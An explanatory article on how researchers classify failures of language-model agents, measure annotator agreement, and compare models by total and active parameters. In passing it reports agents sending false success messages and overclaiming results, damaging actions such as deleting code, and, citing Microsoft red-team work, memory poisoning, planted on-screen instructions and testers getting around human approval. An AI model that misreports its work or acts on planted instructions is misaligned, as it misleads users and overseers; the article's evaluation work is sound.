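# Classifying the failures of language-model agents and comparing models of different sizes

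## What is an agent failure, and what does model size mean?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a database query or a web search and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate web pages, and many of the runs fail. Researchers sort the failed runs into categories and compare the counts between models. The comparison matters partly because models differ enormously in size. If small models fail in different ways from large ones, not just more often, agents built on small models need different safeguards. Testing this requires definitions of "failure" and "size", which are both less precise terms than they seem.

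### One run from start to finish

Take an invented case. A customer of an online clothing shop writes: "Please change my grey wool coat from medium to large." The shop has connected a language model to three tools, which look up an order, change a line of an order and send a message. The run goes like this:

1. The model calls the lookup tool with the customer's name. The tool accepts only order numbers and returns an error message.
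2. The model finds the order number in the customer's e-mail and repeats the call. The tool returns an order with two lines: a grey raincoat in medium and a grey wool coat in medium.
3. The model calls the change tool on the first line, the raincoat, and sets it to large. The tool returns "updated".
4. The model writes to the customer that the coat is now a large, and stops.

The warehouse then packs a large raincoat and a medium wool coat.

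A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness"), supplies the prompts, tools and memory, turns the model's text into tool calls, feeds the results back and enforces limits on time or cost. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent always tests the scaffold and model together. Either one can change while the other stays the same. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, for example, Dubach kept Anthropic's programming scaffold and changed only the model.

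A trace is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls, results and final output. The final message can be false. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but under Anthropic's definition the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The coat run ends with a confident confirmation, and anyone who read only that message would mistake the run for a success.

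### Errors, failures and root causes

An error is a wrong step, which the agent may still repair, while a failure is a run that does not meet the task's check at the end. The coat run contains two errors before the final message. The bad lookup call led to only one extra attempt, but the change to the wrong line ruined the order. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed traces with a total of 3,656 turns, also leaves out errors that an agent corrects without harm to the final outcome. However, it uses "failure" for the first unsuccessful subtask rather than the whole run, so readers who compare papers need to check how each one uses the word.

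Successful runs contain errors too. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, cites earlier research in which many passing runs relied on brittle trial and error. The researchers called these runs "Lucky Passes".

Whether a run counts as a failure also depends on the check, which can itself be faulty. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the user a better result than the expected answer. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found that the instructions could omit where to save a script even though the tests checked only one location. Some recorded failures are therefore due to the test rather than the agent.

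When the agent is at fault, an observer usually notices a symptom first. The coat run has three symptoms: a raincoat in the wrong size, a wool coat that nobody changed, and a false message to the customer. All three happened because the model picked the wrong line of the order. That mistake is the root cause, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have let the run succeed. If the model had picked the right line, the later steps would have been fine, but correcting only the message would have left the order wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one planning error causes four visible defects, and uses a counterfactual test to tell a plausible cause from a symptom.

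In real traces, the origin of a failure and its symptom can be far apart. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to their origins and found a median of five recorded hops between origin and symptom. Of those runs, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. In one collection of traces, the distance varied with the kind of error. Fabricated facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps and misread observations after 8.5, although the second figure is based on only ten cases. Some failures also had no single root cause. In 26 runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure, so fixing the earliest error might not have been enough.

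A symptom also doesn't reliably identify its cause. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) classifies symptoms and causes separately and derives rules that link them. One rule links a symptom, unhandled exceptions (program errors that no code catches), to a cause, faults in how a system passes errors between steps. Its confidence is 0.42, which in the usual sense of the term means that about 42% of the cases with that symptom have that cause.

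### Why a success score is not enough

Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 tasks with the same scaffold, and each succeeds on 60. Someone reads the failed traces and assigns one root cause to each. The figures are invented:

| Root cause | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malformed tool call | 28 | 4 |
| Misread tool result | 6 | 9 |
| Answer sent without a check | 6 | 27 |
| All failed runs | 40 | 40 |

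A validator in the scaffold that caught and repaired every malformed call would raise model A to at most 88 successes and model B to at most 64, even if every repaired run then succeeded. Model B needs a different fix, such as a required check of the database before the final message.

Developers match remedies to causes in roughly this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends retry logic for tool errors, grounding in sources for hallucinations, and hard limits for endless loops. It warns that one visible failure often involves a chain of failures across several of these categories. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) groups root causes by who has to fix them. Machine-learning engineers fix faults in the model, the agent's developers fix faults in the instructions and strategy around the model, and operations staff fix faults in the underlying system.

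Near-ties like the one in the invented example are common in published results. Amazon (2026) included competitors' scores when it released its Ergo model in December. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3 and GPT-6 Astra 71.2 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. On Amazon's internal set of very long tasks, Opus scored 60.1 and Astra 44.9, while on a benchmark of scientific work Astra led by 67.9 to 61.2. These differences make it hard to believe that the two models fail in the same places on DeepSWE, although scores alone don't show where each one fails.

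Traces show details of a run that scores leave out. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, found that a Qwen model used up its whole budget on 37.3% of attempts and that its unsuccessful attempts lasted 48.5 minutes on average, while other failures in the study were brief. The paper cautions that how a run ended does not establish why it ended that way. In 28.0% of model-task pairs, the first three valid attempts included both a success and a failure, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

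Failures also differ in the harm they do. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) contrast a coding agent that makes a small syntax error with one that deletes an entire branch of a project's code. Each counts as one failure in a pass rate. Their review of published evaluations includes agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and benchmarks on which errors in tool use account for more than half the failed tasks. Kirgis and colleagues class the tool-use errors as barriers in the environment that can hide a model's ability, so a low score may reflect the scaffold as much as the model.

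### Total and active parameters

A model's size usually means its parameter count, the number of weights it learns. Training adjusts these weights, which then stay fixed while the model runs. In a dense model, every weight is used to process every token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the largest open models instead use a mixture-of-experts design. Many of their layers contain a large number of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token, so each token uses only some of the model's weights.

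Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters are all its weights, which have to fit in memory. Its active parameters are the weights it uses for a given token, and they largely determine how much arithmetic each token requires. According to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 896 routed experts, of which 16 are active at a time, plus 2 that all tokens share. *Kimi K3*, by the model's developer Moonshot AI, gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, or just under 4% of the total.

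Total and active parameter counts can rank two models in opposite orders. Willison (2026) compares two models from Alibaba. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, while Qwen3.6-27B is dense, so all 27 billion of its parameters are active. The first has almost fifteen times as many parameters in total, but the second has over 50% more active parameters. Alibaba reports that Qwen3.6-27B is better on all major coding benchmarks.

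Whether total or active parameters matter more probably depends on what one wants to predict. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models obscure factual questions and found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy among mixture-of-experts models, against 41% for active parameters. This makes sense because models have to store facts, but the result may not carry over to tool use or the habit of checking an answer. Some recent designs further weaken the link between size and computation. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times for every token, which adds computation without adding parameters.

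### Who publishes the figures

A developer that releases a model's weights also gives away its size, since anyone can count what is in the files. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI and Zhipu among the companies that release them. Amazon joined them with Ergo, whose size and price Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, reports. Current figures look like this:

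| Model | Developer | Total | Active | Active share | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Moonshot AI |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% | Faisal |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% | Dubach |
| Hy4 Preview | Tencent | 770 billion | 49 billion | 6.4% | Willison |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 125 billion | 6 billion | 4.8% | Willison |

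OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are missing from the table. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its annual AI Index, lists all three among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Disclosure varies more by model than by company, since OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Companies that release weights may also disclose little else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, only one of which covers basic model properties. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all release open weights, averaged 30 points, below the overall mean of about 41. Two models of known size may therefore still differ in training data that no outsider can inspect.

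Researchers have tried to estimate the undisclosed sizes. Li calibrated the factual questions on 93 open-weight models, for which the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. The uncertainty is much larger for the closed models. Thompson quotes Li's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, uses how much well-known text a model can reproduce to estimate a lower bound on its size. Outside estimates can be wrong even when a model is partly documented. Before Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true number.

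*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that the information available about a model determines which conclusions researchers can draw from it. A claim that a type of failure becomes rarer as parameters increase must therefore be based only on models with known parameter counts, which excludes most of the strongest ones.

### Why price and product tier are poor substitutes

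A model's price is only a rough guide to its size. Li puts the uncertainty of sizes inferred from price at a factor of two or more, because the cost of running a model also depends on the hardware, the serving software and how many requests the provider processes together. Willison reports that Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and its successor K3.1 Pro in October at $2 and $10. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, the successor has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3. The company also sells a faster version of K3.1 Pro at twice the price.

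The price per token is not a good guide to the cost of a task. Faisal gives Ergo's price as $1 for input and $3 for output, and its output price is less than a third of K3.1 Pro's. Yet on Amazon's internal software tasks, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and K3.1 Pro cost $1.58. The costs were probably this close because Ergo used more tokens.

Product names are also an unreliable guide to a model's size. "Flash" usually suggests a small, fast model, but DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 304 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion, while Tencent's Hy3, which has no such label, has 295 billion. Performance is an unreliable guide too. In August 2026, Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on a composite index of model ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose size is unknown, had the same score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about 63 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, scored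 one point higher.

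## How do researchers draw up categories of failure?

A failure taxonomy consists of named failure modes, a definition for each, and rules for assigning them to runs. No standard taxonomy exists for language-model agents. Published ones have from three to 65 categories. Some sort failures by how the run ended, others by which part of the agent went wrong, which stage of the task failed, or what harm could follow. Two studies of the same traces can therefore report quite different failures without contradicting each other.

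### One run, four labels

In the coat run, the agent changed the raincoat instead of the wool coat and then confirmed the change to the customer. Each basis gives this run a different label:

| Basis | Label for the coat run | What an annotator has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| How the run ended | Ended normally | The last step |
| Part of the agent | Reading of tool results | The order that the tool returned and the line that the agent chose |
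| Stage of the task | Changing the order | The sequence of steps |
| Possible harm | Wrong goods sent, customer misinformed | The final state of the order and what the shop does with it |

Changing one detail of the run can change one label without affecting others. If the scaffold had stopped the agent just before its final message, the ending would be "step limit reached", but the agent would still have misread the order at the same stage. If the order had been for medicine, only the harm label would change.

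Recent studies classify failures in different ways. *ReTerm* (2026), which trains agents to recover from mistakes on the command line, sorts errors roughly by part of the agent: planning, tool use, implementation, verification, and management of time and budget. *CodeTracer* (2026) sorts by stage, with annotators marking every step of a coding run as checking the environment, installing dependencies, inspecting and debugging, patching, or verifying. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real programming sessions, rates the severity of the damage separately from the symptom and the cause.

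Researchers also classify failures by who or what was responsible. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report bugs. They labeled each one by who or what was responsible, the type of failure, the stage, and the capability involved. Their example is a failed tool call, which can look the same to a user whatever the cause. The agent is responsible if it invents a wrong argument, but not if its request is valid and the outside service is down. If the service returns a malformed reply and the agent fails to check it, both contributed.

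Separating agent failures from external ones matters for repairs. The largest group of GitHub failures (771) occurred while agents were carrying out actions, and Li and colleagues attributed 61% of this group to causes outside the agent. They inspected 50 cases and found a visible fix for 17. Developers fixed all ten external failures outside the agent, and four of the seven agent failures in the agent itself. Seventeen cases are too few to establish a reliable rule for repairs, but a single "tool failure" category would have combined problems that call for different fixes.

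### Categories that a program can assign

The cheapest taxonomies use only the ending of a run, which a program can usually read from the log. The best-known early example is AgentBench, a set of eight test environments that included a database, a simulated household and a web shop. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, ran 27 models on it and sorted every run into one of five outcomes:

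- **Completed:** the run ended normally, whether or not the result was correct.
- **Context limit exceeded:** the history of the run outgrew the amount of text that the model could take in.
- **Invalid format:** the model's reply did not follow the required layout.
- **Invalid action:** the layout was right, but the action was not among those allowed or had wrong parameters.
- **Task limit exceeded:** the agent used up its turns or kept repeating itself.

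The commercial models finished more of their runs than the open ones, and all three of the common kinds of breakdown were rarer among them:

| Outcome | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed | 61.5% | 39.1% |
| Context limit exceeded | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Invalid format | 6.0% | 10.4% |
| Invalid action | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Task limit exceeded | 24.9% | 36.9% |

The open models had more trouble following instructions about layout and permitted actions. Invalid formats and actions made up about 39% of their unfinished runs, compared with about 28% for the commercial models. The open models had at most 70 billion parameters, but the developers of the commercial models did not disclose their sizes. The two groups also differed in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

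The outcomes varied even more between environments than between the two groups of models. Invalid formats ended 53.3% of the database runs and 38.5% of the card-game runs, but none in five of the eight environments. Invalid actions ended 64.1% of the household runs. Liu and colleagues explain that the database environment checked the format strictly and allowed no second attempt. In one case GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, described the database command it would use, then gave neither the required label nor a correct command. A scaffold that returned an error message and let the same models try again would have recorded fewer such failures.

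A more serious problem is that "completed" covers most of the wrong answers. In the operating-system environment, 75.0% of runs ended normally, but the average success rate across the 27 models was 10.8%, so at least 64% of all runs there must have ended normally with the wrong result. The coat run would be another example. The categories describe in detail how an agent broke down, but not what it did wrong when a run ended normally.

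Simple divisions of this kind were still in use in 2025, when *MASLab*, a software library for multi-agent systems, sorted incorrect outputs into wrong answers, format errors and others. When one system used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 57.44% of its failures on a mathematics test were format errors and 42.56% were wrong answers. No failures fell under "others", which was almost inevitable because "wrong answers" can include any mistake in reasoning, planning or tool use.

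Later studies kept the categories based on how a run ended and added others that require reading the trace. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, still includes categories for parsing failures, iteration limits, context overflow and timeouts, and it detects the last three mainly from signals in the log. Its other categories include reasoning errors, which leave no such signal, so a language model reads the whole trace to find them and may give one run several labels. Reading the trace captures more of the failures but makes the counts depend on the reader's judgement.

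### How MAST's authors built their categories

The most widely used taxonomy drawn from traces is MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), published in 2025 by a group led from the University of California, Berkeley. It covers systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task, for example with one writing a program and another reviewing it. The researchers studied seven such systems on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators.

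The researchers began with open coding, a method from the social sciences in which annotators read traces and briefly describe whatever went wrong, without a checklist to start from. *AgentRx* (2026), a later study, used the same method. For each failure, its annotators recorded the step number, a short concrete description tied to the trace, and a reason. A note on the coat run might read "step 3: changed the first line of the order, but the customer meant the second".

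Researchers then merge the descriptions into categories. "Changed the wrong line" and "edited the wrong file" might both become "acting on the wrong object". Li and colleagues give explicit rules for this step. They merged labels that referred to the same mechanism, and split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, remedy, or the evidence that reveals them. They kept a new category only if it helped with diagnosis or repair. Researchers usually stop when further traces produce no new categories, a point social scientists call saturation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on research tasks, used this stopping rule.

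MAST's authors then tested whether different people would apply the categories in the same way. Annotators labelled traces independently and compared the results over several rounds, with the categories taking shape as they did so. In the agreement study, three experts labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The final taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups:

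| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
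| Checking of the task | Stopping too early; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the shares of the three groups in one version of MAST as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. It objects that MAST concentrates on design faults, such as ambiguous prompts and badly specified roles. The shares also cover only those seven systems on those tasks, so they do not estimate how often agents in general fail in each way.

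Expert labelling is slow, so MAST also includes a model judge, a language model that reads a trace and assigns the failure modes. Its labels matched the experts' with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which used MAST to study agents that consult a stronger model. Other groups have followed the same procedure. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work in pairs, collected traces, linked failures to the agents' conversation, refined its categories until the annotators agreed, and calibrated a model judge to label the rest. Experts agreed with this judge on 48 of 50 traces, a small sample that gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 99% for the agreement rate.

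MAST has some practical value as a checklist. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, several of whom helped create MAST, had a coding agent pause at set points and check its recent work against the 14 modes. The agent solved 68% of 50 programming tasks, compared with 50% when it did not pause and 60% when it paused to reflect without a checklist. They ran each version only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

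### What an agreement figure means

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters most for rare categories. Suppose two annotators read 100 traces and decide whether each one shows an agent ignoring a warning message. The counts are invented:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
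|---|---:|---:|
| **First annotator: yes** | 2 | 3 |
| **First annotator: no** | 3 | 92 |

The two annotators agree on 94 of the 100 traces, but most of that agreement could arise by chance, because each says yes to 5% of the traces and no to 95%. If they gave those answers at random, both would say yes in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases and both would say no in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. This low value reflects how rarely they agree that the failure is present. At least one annotator saw it in eight traces, but both saw it in only two of these.

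The same 94% agreement can also give a high kappa. If both annotators had said yes to 47 traces and no to another 47, and each had said yes to three that the other said no to, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88. If one annotator had never used the category and the other had used it for five of the 100 traces, they would have agreed on 95% of traces, but kappa would be zero.

The figures for MAST's model judge show the same effect on a smaller scale. If the 94% accuracy and the kappa of 0.77 refer to the same labels, chance agreement was about 74%, because most failure modes are absent from most traces. The experts' kappa of 0.88 provides little evidence about the rare modes, because a failure mode that occurs in one run in twenty would probably appear once or not at all in 15 traces.

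Some researchers avoid kappa for this reason. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports plain agreement of 0.78 instead, because very uneven categories can lower kappa even when annotators nearly always agree. That objection is fair, but plain agreement can be high just because annotators rarely use a category. Readers could calculate both figures from the four counts in the table above, and could also see how often the failure occurred.

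Agreement between annotators depends heavily on how the categories are defined. In a pilot by Li and colleagues, kappas were about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear. They then wrote stricter rules. For example, choosing a bad tool in a plan is a planning failure, while calling the right tool with malformed arguments is an execution failure. A second annotator, who could not see the earlier labels, later reached kappas between 0.65 and 0.71 on 150 of the GitHub failures.

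Some categories are hard to apply consistently however they are worded. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the two human annotators agreed on the cause in 65% of cases and on the severity of the damage in 71%, the lowest rates for any label. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found it easier to settle whether a code file contradicted a report than to judge how deeply an agent had thought, and treats its results on depth as less certain. Counts seem more likely to be stable when annotators can check a category against a file or a database than when they must judge what the agent was "thinking".

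### Lists of possible hazards

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose members attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy with a different purpose. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* describes the work as a failure mode and effects analysis of current and future systems. Engineers use this method to list the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each, so the taxonomy can include failures that no one has yet seen.

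Microsoft's list of agent failures grew out of security work. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) places the list in a series that began in 2019 with a catalogue of failures in traditional AI systems. Many of its entries are therefore attacks. Some, such as one agent impersonating another, are specific to agents. Others are older problems that agents make worse, such as "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false or harmful instructions in the notes an agent keeps between sessions.

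A list of this kind gives no frequencies because it is not based on a sample of runs. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) says that the first version of the taxonomy relied on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling across companies and early experience. The second version, from June 2026, draws on twelve months of attacks on deployed systems and adds seven failure modes. It reports that testers got around human approval at "very high frequency", for instance by wearing people down with requests, but it gives no counts. Even counts would not show how often the systems fail in ordinary use, because the testers were trying to make them fail.

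The coat run fits none of the seven additions, which cover problems such as malicious plug-ins and hidden instructions on a screen. MAST has no category for an agent that follows instructions planted by an attacker. A hazard list helps a developer decide what to test and guard against, including rare but very damaging events, but to compare two models, researchers need to count failures in a defined set of runs.

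### Overlap, detail and leftovers

Failure modes often overlap. Under MAST, one annotator could say the agent in the coat run disobeyed the task specification, because it changed the wrong garment. Another could choose "no or incomplete verification", because it never checked the order before writing to the customer. If its reasoning had mentioned the wool coat, a third category, the mismatch between reasoning and action, would also fit. The root cause was that the agent misread a tool's output, which none of these categories quite describes.

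*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found overlaps of this kind when it mapped MAST's 14 failure modes onto a grid of phases and domains (one domain, for example, is the state of the model and its computing resources). Drifting off the task and acting against one's stated reasoning landed in the same cell. In both, the agent departs from an explicit reference, such as the task or its own plan. Whether to keep the two modes separate depends on how the categories will be used. A developer might address them with different prompts, but someone who only wants to know how often agents lose track of their instructions could merge them.

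When a failed run fits several categories, researchers either choose one main label or allow several. *Ask Your Advisor* does both. It gives every failed run one primary failure mode, which it uses for comparisons, and any number of further labels for other failures present. Using a single label makes the shares add up to 100%, but the choice of label may be arbitrary. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels because a failure can have several interacting causes. The rule for combining annotators' labels also affects the counts. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which brings many agent tests into one format, keeps a label if even one annotator assigns it. This catches more failures than majority voting would, but probably also produces more false alarms.

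Researchers also choose how many categories to use. ReTerm has five, MAST has 14, and Li and colleagues have 65 types in 16 families. Narrower categories correspond more closely to particular repairs, but each contains fewer failures. The three most common of the 65 types account for 599 of the 1,593 failures in that study, which leaves an average of 16 for each of the other 62. In an evaluation with 40 failed runs, most types would have a count of zero or one, and differences between two models would be mostly noise.

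This concentration seems to be common. Cemri and colleagues built a system that generates taxonomies automatically from traces, and in several of its taxonomies the most frequent fifth of the categories covered about 60–80% of the labels. A sensible compromise is to record detailed types within a few broad families and compare models on the families. But agreement can be higher with more categories. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 for the 65 types and 0.61 for their five stages on failures from research papers.

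Any taxonomy also needs a place for runs that fit nowhere else. Li and colleagues have three general labels, which annotators use when they can tell who was responsible but not exactly what went wrong. One of these, for external causes, was the third most common label in the GitHub data, at 6.4%. Many of those reports may have lacked detail. A large leftover category can also mean that the taxonomy is missing something, so researchers need to reread those runs before they interpret the total. An empty leftover category doesn't prove that the taxonomy fits well if another category is broad enough to cover everything, as in MASLab's division.

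### Whether old categories fit new agents

Categories depend on the evidence researchers use to make them. Planning failures made up 8.1% of the records that Li and colleagues examined from papers, but only 0.7% of those from GitHub. Failures of outside tools and services made up 2.8% of the records from papers and 26.3% of those from GitHub. People who file bug reports can see a broken connection more easily than a poor plan, so the difference may come from what people report rather than how the agents fail. Either way, a taxonomy built only from papers would probably have had little detail on broken services.

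Categories drawn up for one kind of system may not fit another. When Li and colleagues tried to describe 50 randomly chosen GitHub failures in MAST's terms, they judged that 39 did not fit. Their own taxonomy had counterparts for all 14 of MAST's modes, although MAST made finer distinctions about coordination between agents. The mismatch is unsurprising because many of the GitHub failures involve software outside the agents, while MAST came from a study of how agents work together.

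Other researchers have altered MAST to suit the systems they study. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) studied single agents that operate a computer through its screen. It dropped the modes that require several agents and reinterpreted others, so that "ignoring another agent's input" became a failure to carry information from one step to the next. It also added a separate category for "grounding", an agent's ability to match an intended action to the right place on the screen. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of MAST's modes, including the loss of conversation history, did not arise because the agents had no shared conversation.

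Cemri and colleagues argue that any fixed list will miss some failures, because some depend on roles, tools or subjects that the people who wrote the list had never seen. A programming agent may choose a quick method where the problem needs a thorough one, and a physics agent may produce tidy equations that break a physical law. Their automatic system made taxonomies for six kinds of task, and these taxonomies had little in common. The average overlap between two of them, measured as the number of shared categories divided by the number of distinct categories in either, was 0.14. Two lists of 16 categories with four in common would have this overlap. When the researchers reduced the lists to general failures, such as looping or running out of context, the overlap rose to 0.50.

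Tailored categories can also fit human judgements better. On TRAIL, a collection of traces with expert labels, a panel of language models agreed with the experts on the broad area of failure with a kappa of 0.68 when it used the automatically generated categories, and 0.52 when it used the collection's 20 handmade ones. But the practical gain over a fixed list was sometimes small. In the test with the coding agent, the agent solved 35 of 50 tasks with the tailored checklist and 34 with MAST's. Part of the system's quality check relies on agreement between language models, and Cemri and colleagues note that such agreement shows only that the categories are consistent, not that they are correct.

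The evidence on whether categories last over time is mixed. Li and colleagues froze their taxonomy and applied it to studies published between July 2025 and September 2026. It covered 68 of 69 new failures, all but a case of "context collapse". This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because the failures came from only 12 papers and a taxonomy with 65 types, some of them general, can fit almost any failure. A new failure can also fit an old category and still differ from the earlier cases in ways that matter.

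Better models can make a once useful category unnecessary or too coarse. AgentBench's context-limit failures came only from two early OpenAI models that could take in about 2,000 tokens. *CLI-Universe* (2026), which generates training tasks for command-line agents, adapted MAST into nine failure modes and had a language model choose the main one for each failed run. For Anthropic's Opus model, the largest category was "weak verification", with 36% of failures. MAST's nearest mode would not separate incomplete checks from missing ones. For the study's own 32-billion-parameter model, the largest group was execution failures, such as repeating the same operation, at 44% compared with 16% for Opus. A taxonomy designed around the smaller model might have had many categories for getting stuck and only one for poor checking.

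Changes to the scaffold have a similar effect. Cemri and colleagues tracked a system that repeatedly changed how its agents were arranged to solve mathematics problems. By the 92nd round, 12 of the 28 failure modes in use midway no longer occurred, but the number of failure labels per round stayed about the same. Most of the remaining labels were for harder cases that the changes had not resolved.

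Separate taxonomies would describe each model best, but a difference between two models means little unless the same categories apply to both. One workable approach is to draw the categories from the traces of all the models being compared, freeze the definitions, and then relabel every run. *AgentRx* did much of this when it froze its categories and relabelled the traces they came from. When a new model produces a failure that the categories don't cover, researchers also need to reread the older models' traces, in case the same failure went unnoticed there.

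## How is a failed run given a category, and how reliable is the label?

A run often contains several errors. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that researched questions online or fixed software, an average of 5.7 per trace. To classify runs, a study therefore needs a rule for choosing which errors to count, and a program, a person or a language model to apply it. Mistakes in labeling can change how two models compare.

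### Which error gets the label

Suppose a customer asks the clothing shop what it costs to send a 3 kg parcel to Norway. The right answer is $31. In this invented run, the agent makes three errors, each of which builds on the one before:

- **Step 2:** The agent opens last year's price list. The prices for Norway happen to be the same as this year's.
- **Step 4:** It takes the price from the row for Sweden, which is $18.
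- **Step 6:** It sends the customer this price without using the shop's price calculator, although its instructions require that check.

Assume that the agent would have misread the current list in the same way. Four common rules then label the run as follows:

| Rule | Step | Label |
|---|---:|---|
| First error | 2 | Wrong source |
| Decisive error | 4 | Misread tool result |
| Last error before the end | 6 | Answer sent without a check |
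| Every error | 2, 4 and 6 | All three |

Research papers usually call the root cause the "decisive error". In this run, it is the misread table at step 4. Using the calculator at step 6 would also have saved the run, but step 4 comes earlier. If a model often fails like this, a study that labels the decisive error will report that the model misreads tables, while a study that labels the last error will report that it forgets to check its answers.

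Real traces have the same structure. *DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing errors, discusses a run from Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failed multi-agent runs. One agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12, another used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the resulting count. Both *DeFA* and the dataset's annotators identify step 16 as the error, but under a different rule it could have been step 12 or step 19.

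The first-error rule can pick up harmless slips and patterns caused by the scaffold. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of traces from agents doing scientific work, 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first tool call, so someone who always guessed that step would be right that often without reading any traces. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* suggests that the scaffold is partly responsible, because an agent's first substantive action is usually a tool call.

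Labelling the last error often takes less work, but that error may be far from the cause. AgentBench does something close to this by categorising how a run ended. Labelling every error avoids having to choose one. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* marked every failure pattern in 100 research runs per model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the four most common patterns appeared in 82, 77, 75 and 74 of the runs. Overclaiming (77 runs) is therefore very common, but the counts don't measure how many runs would have succeeded without it. A model that works for longer also has more chances to make an error, so it may receive more labels.

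### Correcting a step and running again

Calling an error decisive means claiming that the run would have succeeded without it. The direct way to test this claim is the counterfactual test, which involves keeping the run up to the error, replacing the wrong step with a correct one, and letting the agent continue from there.

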